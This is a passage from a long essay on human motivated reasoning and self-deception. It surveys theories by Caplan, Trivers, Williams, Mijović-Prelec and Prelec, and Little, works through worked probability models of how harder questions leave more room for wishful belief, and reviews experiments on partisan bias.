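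Caplan's main example is politics. A man who votes for a tariff on foreign steel because he is proud of his country's steelworks loses almost nothing by being wrong about tariffs, since his vote will almost certainly not decide the election. If he runs a workshop, he may still buy foreign steel because it is cheaper. Caplan's account differs from the older idea of rational ignorance, in which voters don't study tariffs because studying takes time. An ignorant voter should be unsure, but Caplan's voter has strong opinions and dislikes hearing them challenged.

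Caplan's theory has trouble explaining the owner. She will lose her house if she is wrong, so the theory implies that she should judge her own shop more carefully than a friend's, but she judges it less carefully. People who refuse an HIV test also risk harm, because they may miss treatment that works. Caplan can answer that fear and pride are sometimes strong enough to outweigh such losses. But if the only evidence of their strength is that people accept the losses, the theory can explain any choice after the fact. It is better at predicting changes. Other things being equal, a belief should become more accurate when being wrong would do the believer more harm.

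Theories based on comfort have a different problem, which is that many motivated beliefs are unpleasant. Partisans exaggerate crime and economic trouble when the other party is in power, and they overstate how badly their opponents treat them. Bénabou and Tirole can account for these beliefs because they count group identity among the things people value, but that explanation no longer relies on comfort.

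### Persuading others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, and von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. Liars give themselves away, partly because they are nervous and partly because it is hard to keep both the truth and the lie in mind. Someone who believes her own story has neither difficulty, so a shop owner asking the bank for another loan will be more convincing if she really expects the shop to recover. This is strategic self-deception, which serves a purpose whether or not the person is aware of that purpose. Its drawback is that an owner who gets the loan then spends it on a shop that may not recover.

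Williams applies this idea to groups. He compares partisans to press secretaries, whose job is to present their employer in the best light. People who identify with a party want it to win, and so become its unpaid advocates. He says that wanting to argue for a conclusion makes people believe it, and cites experiments in which people's private opinions shifted towards the side the experimenters had randomly assigned them. Press secretaries also have reason to spread alarming news about the other side, so the theory can explain beliefs that frighten the people who hold them.

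Williams's account also explains why partisans don't believe just anything. A press secretary who denies what everyone can see is useless. During the Iraq war, a sample of Democrats and Republicans came to agree about how many American soldiers had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. They still disagreed about whether the death toll was high or low and why no weapons had been found. When the economy is so bad that everyone admits it, partisans argue about whom to blame. Kunda would expect the same limits, but she thinks people have to convince themselves, while Williams thinks they have to be able to convince others.

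Williams admits that one finding fits his theory badly. Partisans often avoid hearing the other side's arguments, although an advocate should want to know them to prepare an answer. He offers two possible explanations for future research. Avoiding the arguments may show loyalty to the group, or people may prefer to hear them from friendly sources who have already made them look foolish.

The post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* on the forum LessWrong raises a broader difficulty for the persuasion theory, which is that people also fool themselves when nobody is there to persuade. Someone playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten in the evening knows that he should go to bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural place to stop and that half an hour won't make much difference. Self-deception can also make things worse when there is an audience. People who have done something wrong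 often convince themselves that it was minor, when a plain apology would have served them better. The post accepts the persuasion theory for some cases, such as a man who is two hours late to collect his partner and convinces himself that he had a good reason.

The post proposes instead that motivated reasoning was never useful. Humans evolved long-term planning recently, on top of an older process that seeks whatever will feel good soon. That process tries out thoughts until one, such as "this isn't a natural place to stop," gets past the planner. A commenter objected that this doesn't explain people who overrate their lottery tickets, since they get no immediate reward unless the belief itself is pleasant. The post also relies on everyday examples. A defender of von Hippel and Trivers could say that a habit that evolved to help deceive others also operates when people are alone. That is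 possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because self-deception would then fit the theory with or without an audience.

### Being one's own audience

Another answer is that the person fooling herself is her own audience. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, begin with a doctoral student at a sherry party. With almost nothing to show for some six years of work, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. Perhaps she believed her own claim, partly because she had repeated it so often, or perhaps she knew better but couldn't bear to say so or to hear it from someone else.

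Their theory covers both. It assumes that people can't directly observe some of their own traits and beliefs, so they learn about themselves from what they say and do, much as an onlooker would. A statement can then be good or bad news for the person who makes it. In symbols, the value of an action or statement $x$ is

$$V(x) = u(x,\theta^{\circ}) + \lambda \sum_{\theta} v(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid x)$$

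Here $\theta$ is the hidden trait, such as how healthy a person's heart is, and $\theta^{\circ}$ is its true value. The first term, $u$, is the ordinary payoff. In the second, $v(\theta)$ is how good it would feel to learn that the trait has a certain value, and $p(\theta \mid x)$ is how probable she thinks that value is after seeing herself do $x$. The weight $\lambda$ is how much she cares about such news. In Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, keeping an arm in the water for longer lowers the first term because it hurts, but raises the second because it seems to be a sign of a healthy heart.

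Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the theory on 85 Princeton students who knew no Korean. The students classified each of 100 Korean characters as more male-looking or more female-looking. The right answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said, and each right answer earned two cents. The students then went through the same characters again in a new order, but this time they guessed the sex of each character before it appeared. A right guess also earned two cents, and nobody learned any results until the end. A $40 bonus went to the three best guessers in one group and to the three best classifiers in the other.

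A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a character that looks female can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. The second choice can make her feel that she is doing well, but it may lose her two cents and can't make her guess right, because the answers are already fixed. To allow for ordinary changes of mind, the researchers compared how often students changed their original classification to agree with their guess and how often they changed it to disagree.

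| The $40 bonus was for | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to disagree with the guess | Students biased by more than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best classifying | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% of trials | 53% |
| The best guessing | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% of trials | 73% |

Students in both groups leaned towards their guesses, and they leaned more when the bonus depended on guessing. Pressing the key for "male" might make a character look more male even to a student with no wish to see it that way. That could explain why students leaned at all, but not why one group leaned more, unless the bonus also made students pay more attention to their guesses. The 30 most biased students had been the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2%, and fell to 62.8% in the second, which cost them only about seven cents. Caplan would expect people to indulge themselves when it costs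 so little.

The most biased students also seem to have gained little from their bias. Twenty moderately biased students agreed with their own guesses 63% of the time, and their confidence rose when they did. The most biased students agreed 76% of the time and did so quickly, but their confidence did not rise. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think these students had stopped believing themselves, since blind guesses would not be right that often.

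The theory explains why they might carry on anyway. Let $a$ be what a right guess is worth to a student and $c$ what a right classification is worth. Suppose she has guessed "male" and is certain that the character is female. If she classifies it as female, she knows that her guess was wrong. If she always agrees with her guesses, she learns nothing from agreeing, and the chance that this one was right still looks like 50%. By agreeing she therefore keeps half of $a$, weighted by $\lambda$, but loses $c$, so she will agree whenever $\lambda a / 2 > c$. The same reasoning applies to the dissertation. The student may not be much reassured by saying that she will finish, but she would entirely believe herself if she said that she wouldn't.

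Students like these say something false without clearly believing it, so they may not be self-deceived in the sense of holding a false belief. The researchers inferred how aware the students were of their bias from their answers and confidence, rather than measuring it directly. They also found little sign that the bias was stronger for more ambiguous characters, which is a difficulty for the view that wishes need uncertainty to influence belief. But people agreed on a character's sex only 60 to 65% of the time on average, so few of the characters can have been clear.

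## Why would a harder question leave more room for self-deception?

Adam Smith called self-deception "the source of half the disorders of human life". According to *The harder it is to find the truth*, most scholars took something like this for granted until about a decade ago, when some researchers began to doubt that wishes do much to shape belief. The essay's thesis is that wishes can more easily shape what people believe when a question is harder.

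Kunda's limit, which Williams (2022) also states in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, is that people can only bring themselves to believe things they can find rationalizations for. Rationalizations are easier to find for some questions than for others. A shop owner who has just counted £300 in the till can't persuade herself that it holds £800. But if she wonders whether the shop will recover by next summer, she can find true and relevant facts on both sides. So if people need a justification to believe what they wish were true, and there are more justifications for wrong answers to hard questions, wishes should produce more false beliefs on hard questions.

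Either step could fail. Some people don't mind lacking a justification, as Cusimano and Lombrozo found for beliefs with moral benefits, so their wishes could shape their answers to easy questions too. And someone who notices that a question is hard may decide that she doesn't know, instead of settling on the answer she likes.

### Weighing a wish against the evidence

*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument with a model of people judging whether news stories on contested subjects are true. True and false stories are equally common. Suppose a man who opposes immigration reads a story that reflects well on immigrants. His impression of whether it is true is right with probability $q$. The question is easy for him if $q$ is 0.9, and he is guessing if $q$ is 0.5.

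A correct answer he likes is worth 1 to him, a correct answer he dislikes is worth $1-v$, and a wrong answer is worth 0. Here $v$ is the strength of his wish. It is 0 if he only wants to be right, and close to 1 if he gets almost nothing from being right about bad news.

Now suppose he has the unwelcome impression that the story is true. If he calls it true, he will be right with probability $q$, so he can expect $q(1-v)$. If he calls it false, he will be right with probability $1-q$, and he can expect $1-q$. He therefore follows the evidence only if

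$$q(1-v) \ge 1-q, \quad \text{which means} \quad v \le \frac{2q-1}{q}.$$

The limit on $v$ is 0.89 when $q$ is 0.9, and 0.33 when $q$ is 0.6. For a man whose $v$ is 0.5, the choice looks like this:

| What he can expect | Easy question ($q = 0.9$) | Hard question ($q = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| From following the unwelcome evidence | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| From giving the answer he likes | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the same wish, he accepts the unwelcome answer on the easy question and rejects it on the hard one. If every strength of wish between 0 and 1 is equally common in a population, the share of people who would reject unwelcome evidence is $(1-q)/q$, which is 11% on the easy question and 67% on the hard one.

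Cefala and colleagues state the condition more generally, for any starting probability $\pi$ that a story is true. The person accepts an unwelcome true story if $q \ge (1-\pi)/(1-\pi v)$, which gives the limit above when $\pi$ is one half.

They also let people choose how much to find out. A higher $q$ costs effort, and costs less for people with more cognitive ability. Nobody would pay for an impression that he was going to ignore. So when true and false stories are equally common, each person either learns something and follows it, or learns nothing and always gives the answer he likes. He learns only if he can find a $q$ for which

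$$\frac{q(2-v)}{2} - \frac{C(q)}{\theta} \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

Here $C(q)$ is the cost of reaching that level of accuracy and $\theta$ is his ability. The half on the right is what he would get from always giving the answer he likes.

Suppose the cost of learning, after allowing for ability, is $k(q-0.5)^2$, where $k$ is larger for a harder topic. When $k$ is 1, the man whose $v$ is 0.5 does best to learn until he is right 87.5% of the time. After the cost, that is worth 0.516, slightly more than the 0.5 he gets without learning. When $k$ rises to 1.25, the best he can do by learning is worth only 0.488, so he stops learning altogether. Someone with no wish would still learn, but their accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%.

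Cefala and colleagues' first proposition is that the gap between people's accuracy on welcome truths and on unwelcome ones shrinks as ability rises. Greater ability makes learning easier, so they conclude that harder topics should have the opposite effect and lead to more motivated reasoning. They interpret their surveys in three European countries as fitting this pattern. But the proposition assumes that clever people care no more than others about which answer is true. If clever people care more, greater ability may not reduce the gap.

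Also, the model is about answers, which can differ from beliefs. The man who calls the story false when $q$ is 0.6 may still think it 60% likely to be true, in which case he has given an answer he likes without deceiving himself. Cefala and colleagues suggest that people probably remember news as simply true or false, because a degree of confidence is harder to recall. If so, he may later remember the story as false and forget his doubts.

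They also show that the results stay the same if the wish affects what people expect to be true. Suppose the man starts out 70% sure that a story like this is false, and then follows Bayes' rule. After getting the impression that it is true, he is still 61% sure that it is false when $q$ is 0.6, but only 21% sure when $q$ is 0.9. This time he actually believes the falsehood on the hard question. However, the calculation is the same whether he was 70% sure because of his hopes or because most such stories he had checked were false.

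### Finding one source that agrees

People can also get the answer they want by choosing which evidence to keep. Suppose the shop owner asks five retired shopkeepers whether her shop can survive. It can't, but she will remember any yes and forget the rest. If the shopkeepers judge independently and each is right with probability $q$, the chance that at least one says yes is $1-q^5$.

| | Each source is right 60% of the time | Each source is right 95% of the time |
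|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the false answer | 92% | 23% |
| Most of the five support it | 32% | 0.1% |

The second row shows how often she would be wrong if she honestly went with the majority. On the hard question, she would often be wrong even if she had no preferred answer, but if she selects her evidence, she can almost certainly believe what she likes.

The support she finds on the hard question also looks more respectable. When she finds any, at least two shopkeepers are on her side 72% of the time. When she finds any on the easy question, 90% of the time she has to side with one shopkeeper against four. If she needs to feel reasonable, as Kunda thinks people do, doing so is much harder.

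Even when a question is easy, she can find support for a false answer by searching longer. With fifty sources that are each right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one supports the false answer is again 92%. In an evening online, a person can find someone who agrees with her about almost anything, however settled it is. When the question is harder, she doesn't have to search as long or ignore as much evidence.

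Real sources also copy one another. If all five shopkeepers were repeating the same trade magazine, the chance of finding support would fall to 40% on the hard question and 5% on the easy one. But when the magazine was wrong, all five would support her, and she might not realise they shared a source.

### Late answers and excusable mistakes

A tracker who follows the wrong trail will know by evening, but a mistake about how the world began has no such immediate consequence. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams says he is no expert on hunter-gatherers, but he gives the example of the San people of the Kalahari, who reason with one another in sophisticated ways about tracking and hunting. People in every society seem to expect reasons for claims about practical matters like these, but not always for claims about the distant past or the supernatural, where beliefs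 often serve to hold a community together.

This comparison can't separate the effects of slow feedback from those of low stakes. A tracker who is wrong also goes hungry, so Caplan would expect him to be careful even if he never learned where the animal had gone.

In the model of Cefala and colleagues, weak feedback matters even when the stakes stay the same. They consider someone who has already given an answer and then receives a report that is right with probability $r$. Suppose the man has a welcome impression that a story is false, and then a fact-checker reports that it is true. He should change his answer if

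$$q < \frac{r(1-v)}{1-rv}.$$

The paper prints a plus sign in the denominator, but its assumptions lead to the minus sign used here. If a man's impression is right 70% of the time and the fact-checker is right 75% of the time, he would change his answer if he were neutral, because the fact-checker is more reliable. If his $v$ is 0.5, he would change it only if his impression were right less than 60% of the time, so he keeps it. If the fact-checker were right 95% of the time, that limit would rise to 90%, and he would change his answer.

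A convenient mistake also looks more innocent when the question is hard. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that the owner honestly followed the majority of her five shopkeepers or kept the answer she liked. If she gets the easy question wrong, the onlooker can be more than 99% sure that she kept the answer she liked. If she gets the hard question wrong, the onlooker can only be about 74% sure, because honest people are often wrong about hard questions. So someone who cares about her reputation risks less by believing what she likes when the question is hard. The owner may also be judging her own honesty, as in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's theory, and if the shop fails, she can tell herself that anybody would have got the question wrong.

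People can use difficulty as an excuse even when a question isn't very hard. In experiments in *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026), readers offended by a piece of research were more likely to call the text incomprehensible, a response the paper labels "motivated confusion". They also dismissed the researchers as both unintelligent and cunning, and the findings as both absurd and old news. Someone trying to persuade a neutral judge would surely notice that these complaints conflict. Calling a question too difficult, by contrast, requires no argument. Researchers can't measure how hard a question is by asking people, since what people want to believe may affect their answers.

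### Choosing whom to trust

A person who listens to two weather forecasters for a month will have a fair idea of which one is better, but she may listen to two economists argue about a tariff for ten years and still have no idea, because so much else affected prices in the meantime. So she has the least evidence about which expert to believe on the questions where she most needs one, and it becomes easier to believe the one she wants to be right.

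Someone who misjudges a source's reliability may reason correctly from then on. Suppose she is 70% sure of something, and a source that is right 90% of the time tells her the opposite. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to 21%. If she thinks the source is right only 55% of the time, the same rule leaves her 66% sure. According to *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), people reasoning towards a wanted conclusion treat sources that disagree with them as less reliable. The paper also cites a study in which people choosing what political information to read online spent more time on material that matched their views, regardless of the source's quality.

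People can also trust too much. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had people play games in which a sender who knows something decides how much of it to reveal. A sensible reader of a vague message asks what the sender is leaving out. Compared with when the subject was neutral, people were less suspicious when suspicion would have led to an unflattering answer about themselves, but no more suspicious when it would have led to a flattering one. At least in these games, then, wishful thinking worked by reducing people's skepticism, which is easier when a message leaves something unsaid.

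### Caution and having no opinion

Hard questions can make people careful instead. *Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,245 people, who valued bets less when they found them complex. In one experiment, a computer drew a ball, and participants used some information to work out how likely each of two colours was. They said how much they valued a bet on each colour that paid $30, and a lottery with a 50% chance of the same prize.

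One of the two colours must have a probability of at least a half. So at least one of the bets should be worth as much to someone as the lottery, whatever she believes about the ball and however much she dislikes risk. But on average, people valued the bets at $12.70 and the lottery at $14.30. When the researchers gave people a problem with the same arithmetic but without the conceptual difficulty, the gap disappeared. The gap was largest among people who were unsure of their answers and who, in a separate test, also disliked bets with unknown odds.

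In another experiment, participants looked at two circles of dots and bet on which had more. Those who were less confident than most valued their preferred bet at about a dollar less than the lottery. De Clippel and colleagues think complexity feels to people like not knowing the odds, and that many respond cautiously.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people always fill gaps in their knowledge with something pleasant. But the participants had no reason to want one colour or circle over another, so the results don't show what happens when caution conflicts with a wish. The experiments also measured how much people would pay for a bet, and someone can pay less without changing her mind about who will win. A voter can form an opinion about the causes of inflation without placing a bet.

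Caution may even lead people to the same choice as wishful thinking. De Clippel and colleagues note that people faced with a complex decision often avoid it or fall back on the default. The shop owner's default is to open on Monday morning. Closing would mean ending the lease, selling the stock and telling her father, and if this seems too complicated to think about, she may carry on out of caution.

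Caution also requires people to notice that a question is hard, and participants in Musolff and Zimmermann's study became more confident when the sums were harder. A hard question may leave the most room for wishful thinking when the evidence is weak but doesn't feel weak.

The model of Cefala and colleagues doesn't include "I don't know" as an answer, but it is easy to add. Suppose that answer is worth 0.42 to the man whose $v$ is 0.5. On the easy question, he still accepts unwelcome evidence, because he expects 0.45 from doing so. On the hard question, he now says "I don't know" when the evidence is unwelcome. When the evidence is welcome, he believes it, because he expects 0.6 from doing so. If the unwelcome answer is true, he will hold the false belief 40% of the time rather than always, but he will never believe the truth. He is wrong less often, but his bias now looks like modesty.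 A man who valued "I don't know" at 0.65 would say it on the hard question whichever way his evidence pointed.

### Four hypotheses

An experimenter could test the argument directly if she could vary a question's difficulty and people's desire for a particular answer independently. She would need four groups, so that people with and without that desire each answered either an easy or a hard question. The true answer would be unwelcome to those with the desire. The invented percentages below show how many people in each group would answer wrongly under four hypotheses.

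| | Easy question, no wish | Easy question, wish | Hard question, no wish | Hard question, wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only limits matter | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Only motives matter | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Both matter and their effects add | 5% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Hardness multiplies the effect of the motive | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If only limits matter, giving people a wish changes nothing, and if only motives matter, making the question harder changes nothing. If both matter, the first three groups can't show whether their effects add or multiply. In this example, the wish adds 5 points to the error rate on the easy question in either case. On the hard question, it adds 5 points if the effects add and 30 if they multiply. So finding that people make more mistakes on hard questions and lean towards what they want doesn't support the essay's thesis over the simpler idea that two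 separate causes are at work. The thesis is true only if the lean grows as the question gets harder.

The experimenter has to assign the wish herself, because people who already have a stake in the answer probably started with different beliefs from people who don't. Bayes' rule gives those earlier beliefs more influence when the evidence is weak. The man who started out 70% sure followed the rule and still ended up wrong on the hard question only. Many people like him would produce the fourth pattern without any bias in how they handled the evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, give this kind of resemblance between biased and unbiased reasoning as the reason disputes about partisan motives are so hard to resolve.

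A researcher also has to decide beforehand how to measure the effect. In the example of the five shopkeepers, choosing what to hear raises the error rate from 32% to 92% on the hard question, and from 0.1% to 23% on the easy one. The increase in percentage points is larger on the hard question, at 60 compared with 23. The relative increase is far larger on the easy question, where errors become about two hundred times as common, compared with three times on the hard one. For most purposes the percentage-point increase matters more, because it shows how many more people end up with a false belief. But a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could find support for a larger effect on either question.

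Two levels of difficulty may not be enough either. If people begin to say "I don't know" once a question becomes hard enough, the wish could have its greatest effect on moderately hard questions, and comparing only the easiest and hardest would then show little difference. Experimenters would do better to use several levels, let people say they have no opinion, and record whether they say so more often when the evidence is unwelcome.

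## Why does the same evidence so often fit both explanations?

On the questions people care about most, researchers usually have to study people who already believe what they want to be true. Psychologists faced this problem long before they studied partisans, when they tried to explain why people take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else.

### Credit and blame

A shop owner credits her window display for a good December and blames the roadworks for a bad March. Psychologists call this pattern the self-serving bias, and the obvious explanation is that she wants to think well of herself.

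In 1972 Daryl Bem suggested that a person could reason this way without wanting anything. Donelson Forsyth and Barry Schlenker summarised his argument in *Attributing the causes of group performance* (1977). Someone who expects to succeed will put a success down to something about herself, such as her skill, and look for an outside cause if she fails. Someone who expects to fail should blame herself for a failure and put a success down to luck. Dale Miller and Michael Ross added in 1975 that most people have succeeded at most of what they have tried, especially college students, who were most of the people psychologists tested.

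Miller and Ross also reviewed the earlier experiments. They found some evidence that people take credit for success but little that they deny blame for failure, even though wounded pride should matter most after a failure.

Even an experiment on people who expect to fail doesn't decide between the explanations, because neither theory specifies what the people expected or wanted. Suppose a student who has always been bad at maths passes an exam. Bem's theory predicts that she will attribute the pass to an easy paper, while the motivational theory predicts that she will flatter herself by taking the credit. But if she takes the credit, a psychologist who agrees with Bem can suppose that she had revised hard and expected to do better this time. If she is modest, a psychologist who favours motives can suppose that she doesn't want anyone to expect another pass.

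Forsyth and Schlenker also noted that self-serving explanations weaken when the situation is clear, when onlookers know enough to contradict them, or when later events could prove them wrong. Kunda would expect this, because each condition makes a justification harder to find. But a cognitive account also predicts weaker effects when the situation is clear, because honest expectations then matter less. And a person who drops a self-serving explanation in front of well-informed onlookers may have been boasting all along, without deceiving herself.

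### A contest that neither side could win

In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi judged the debate between the two theories inconclusive. As *Psychological Elitism* (2026) restates their point, for every cognitive explanation someone can offer a competing motivational one. Tetlock and Antony Manstead later added a third possibility, that people who seem to have changed their minds may only be trying to impress others. When the owner tells the bank manager about the roadworks, she may be honestly mistaken, deceiving herself, or trying to make a good impression.

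Tetlock and Levi advised researchers to stop setting the theories against each other and to describe exactly how people arrive at an explanation. Anderson and Slusher (1986) took the advice and proposed that this happens in two steps. A motive first affects which background knowledge a person calls on, and she then uses that knowledge to choose a cause. So the owner's pride may bring the roadworks to mind, and she may then reason just as Bem described. A psychologist who studied only the second step would see no motive in it.

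The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, looking back over the debate, listed both Tetlock and Levi's argument that neither side could ever win and Kunda's conclusion that one side had. Kunda was confident because she and others had created motives in the laboratory, for instance by persuading students that introversion was desirable. But researchers cannot assign students a political party or a lifelong view of the death penalty, and on subjects like these the same evidence again fit both explanations.

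### Two studies of the death penalty

For their 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 undergraduates, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Every student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. The researchers swapped the findings for half the students, so that neither method always went with the same result.

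For each study, the students read a summary of the finding and then a longer account of the method, with critics' objections and the replies to them. Both sides judged the study that supported their view to be better, whichever method it had used. At the end, both sides reported that their views had grown stronger.

Because of the swap, the students can't simply have been choosing the better method. They seem to have preferred the study that gave the answer they wanted, but people with no preference for either answer can produce the same difference in ratings.

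Suppose that a study is either sound, in which case it reports the truth, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin flip. Any study has a 60% chance of being sound. One now reports that a certain claim is false. If the claim is true, only a worthless study could report this, and the chance is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the claim is false, a sound study will always report it and a worthless one will do so half the time, which makes 0.8. For a reader who was 90% sure of the claim, the chance that the study is sound is now

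$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{reports false}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.06}{0.26} \approx 0.23.$$

| | Reader who was 90% sure of the claim | Reader who was 10% sure of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound, before its result | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after its result | 23% | 73% |
| Chance that the claim is true, after the result | 69% | 3% |

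The two readers now disagree sharply about the quality of the same study. This could happen even if neither cared about the claim, which might concern the melting point of an alloy. Both have also become less confident in the claim, as they should given the study's result.

Suppose a second study, with the same 60% chance of being sound, reports that the claim is true. The first reader goes back to being 90% sure. She gives the study on her side a 0.68 probability of being sound and the other study 0.08. The second reader goes back to 10%, with the ratings reversed. This reproduces the students' ratings but not the hardening of their views, because both readers end up where they began.

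Without a motive, the hardening needs another cause. Benoît and Dubra suggest a background question on which the two sides already disagree. A simple reasoning error could also produce it. A reader is right to lower her opinion of a study that contradicts her, but if she then uses that lower opinion to decide how far to change her mind, she counts her starting belief twice. If she makes this mistake with both studies, starting with the one that reports the claim is false, a reader who began 90% sure of the claim ends at 97%, and one who began at 10% ends at 2%. They move apart on the same mixed evidence, though neither needs to want a particular answer. The students' views may also have shifted less than they thought, since Lord, Ross and Lepper asked them to judge the change themselves.

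A motive can produce the same pattern. The Cultural Cognition Project, Dan Kahan's research group, describes people who credit evidence according to whether it suits their ideology. Their ideology shapes both their earlier beliefs and how they read the evidence, so the earlier beliefs appear to distort the reading, although that link is spurious.

An earlier belief, like a wish, affects the rating most when the reader can't easily judge the methods for herself. If she could instead tell from the description that the study was 95% likely to be sound, she would still think it 79% likely to be sound after the unwelcome result, and her confidence in the claim would fall from 90% to 19%.

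### Fifty-one experiments

Many researchers have since used the same basic design. They give participants otherwise identical information, but vary whether it favours or goes against each person's political side. In 2019 Peter Ditto and his colleagues pooled 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, on subjects including gun control, abortion, immigration and taxes. Liberals and conservatives both rated the information as more valid or convincing when it favoured their side, and to about the same degree.

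Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that this might be rational updating, "a case of beliefs affecting beliefs rather than desires affecting beliefs". Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that they had planned for this objection by leaving out experiments that only asked people for their views on the issue afterwards, because earlier beliefs ought to affect those views. They kept experiments that asked people to judge the information itself. They argued that Bayes' rule does not specify how to judge a study's quality, and that a person who judged studies only by whether they agreed with her could never learn that she was wrong.

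The last point is correct, but the reader in the table is not such a person. She rates the study lower because it contradicts her, yet still changes her mind a good deal. When a reader is unsure of a study's quality, Bayes' rule requires her to take the result into account in judging it. Ditto and colleagues have a stronger case if the question is strictly about method, such as whether the researchers picked comparable states. A surprising result is little evidence about that when she can read the description herself. A participant asked to rate how well a study "was done" may be judging either its overall quality or only its method.

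They also showed 401 members of the American public one of four typical results and asked whether it was evidence of bias. More than 90% said yes in every case, and 98% did so when the result was that people rate a study's methods more favourably if it supports their politics. But most people also ignore how rare green cabs are when they judge a witness, so their intuitions about probability are a poor guide. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that bias should be measured against a worked-out model of the best possible answer, which can differ from what experimenters expect. And the reader who counts her starting belief twice is biased by anyone's standard, even though she has no motive.

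Some of the experiments are much harder to explain without a motive. In one, people were more willing to count an unclear ballot mark as a valid vote when it was for their own candidate. In another, people thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party had used it. Few people have earlier beliefs about which marks count, and the belief that one's own side is more honest has no obvious bearing on either judgment. Ditto and colleagues concede that experiments on policies are weaker evidence, because a voter who knows nothing about a proposal can sensibly follow a party she trusts.

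Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the general objection in 2020 that the conclusions partisans want to reach are mostly the ones they already believe. When an experimenter changes whether a study suits someone's politics, she also changes whether it fits that person's other beliefs, so either could explain how the person judges the study. Williams points out that beliefs can distort reasoning even when nobody has a stake in them. For example, people are more likely to accept an argument as logically valid if they agree with its conclusion, even one as neutral as "Roses are living things".

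The psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts that earlier beliefs may produce the results, but suggests that people hold those beliefs because they were motivated to. He may well be right, but as Williams notes, the experiments begin after the beliefs have formed, so they cannot show where the beliefs came from. To find out, a researcher would have to ask whether wishes affected how people interpreted evidence they met years ago, which is the original question again.

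### An honest double for every wishful thinker

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little shows that, on one natural way of describing motivated reasoning, every person with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. If motivated reasoning works this way, collecting more data on what people believe after seeing evidence can't tell the two explanations apart.

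A simple version shows why. Suppose that a wish multiplies a person's odds by a fixed amount $w$:

$$\text{odds believed} = w \times \text{prior odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

Multiplication can be done in any order, so $w$ times one person's prior odds could equally be someone else's honest prior. One shop owner honestly starts at 3 to 1 that her shop will survive. Another has evidence for no better than even odds, but her wish triples them to 3 to 1. As before, each losing quarter halves the odds for both.

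| Losing quarters | What the honest owner believes | What the wishful owner believes | What the wishful owner would believe without her wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 6% |

Nobody could tell the owners apart by watching how they respond to their accounts, because the wishful owner also changes her mind eventually. Critics of motivated reasoning often cite experiments in which partisans changed their minds after reading good arguments against their own side. These experiments rule out people who never listen, but a person with this sort of wish does listen and just starts with a more optimistic belief than she should.

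A researcher can't settle the matter by knowing what someone believed before and after, either. Little and Nunnari point out that she also has to know how strong the evidence was, and there is no agreed figure for the strength of a losing quarter.

When Democrats and Republicans respond differently to the same report, the difference does not show that either group's reasoning is motivated. Benoît and Dubra found a set of honest beliefs that would produce the same responses, but their finding does not show that wishes played no part.

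Little's proof assumes that the wish acts as a steady push. If the wishful owner sold the shop to a stranger and so lost her stake in it, her estimate should drop to what the accounts support, while the honest owner's should not change. Wishes might also act on only some pieces of evidence, depending on the order in which they arrive. Experimenters have built tests around such cases. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), for example, used messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about their source.

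### Judging theories by more than fit

Williams accepts that the surveys and most of the experiments fit both explanations. He welcomes better experiments but doubts that they will end the dispute, because a critic with enough imagination can always think of some honest belief that would have produced the same result. He thinks theories should be judged on more than whether they fit the results. Scientists also prefer a theory that is simple, agrees with what they know from elsewhere, brings many findings together and makes surprising predictions. He thinks his theory that partisans behave like unpaid press secretaries meets these standards better than any theory that leaves out motives.

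Williams's strongest evidence is that sports fans, ethnic groups and nations in conflict all tend to see events in their own side's favour. In the 1950s Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a film of a rough American football match between their teams. The Princeton students saw about twice as many fouls by the Dartmouth team as the Dartmouth students did. Williams can explain both fans and partisans by loyalty to their own side. Someone who explains partisans by the news they read needs another explanation for the fans, who all watched the same film.

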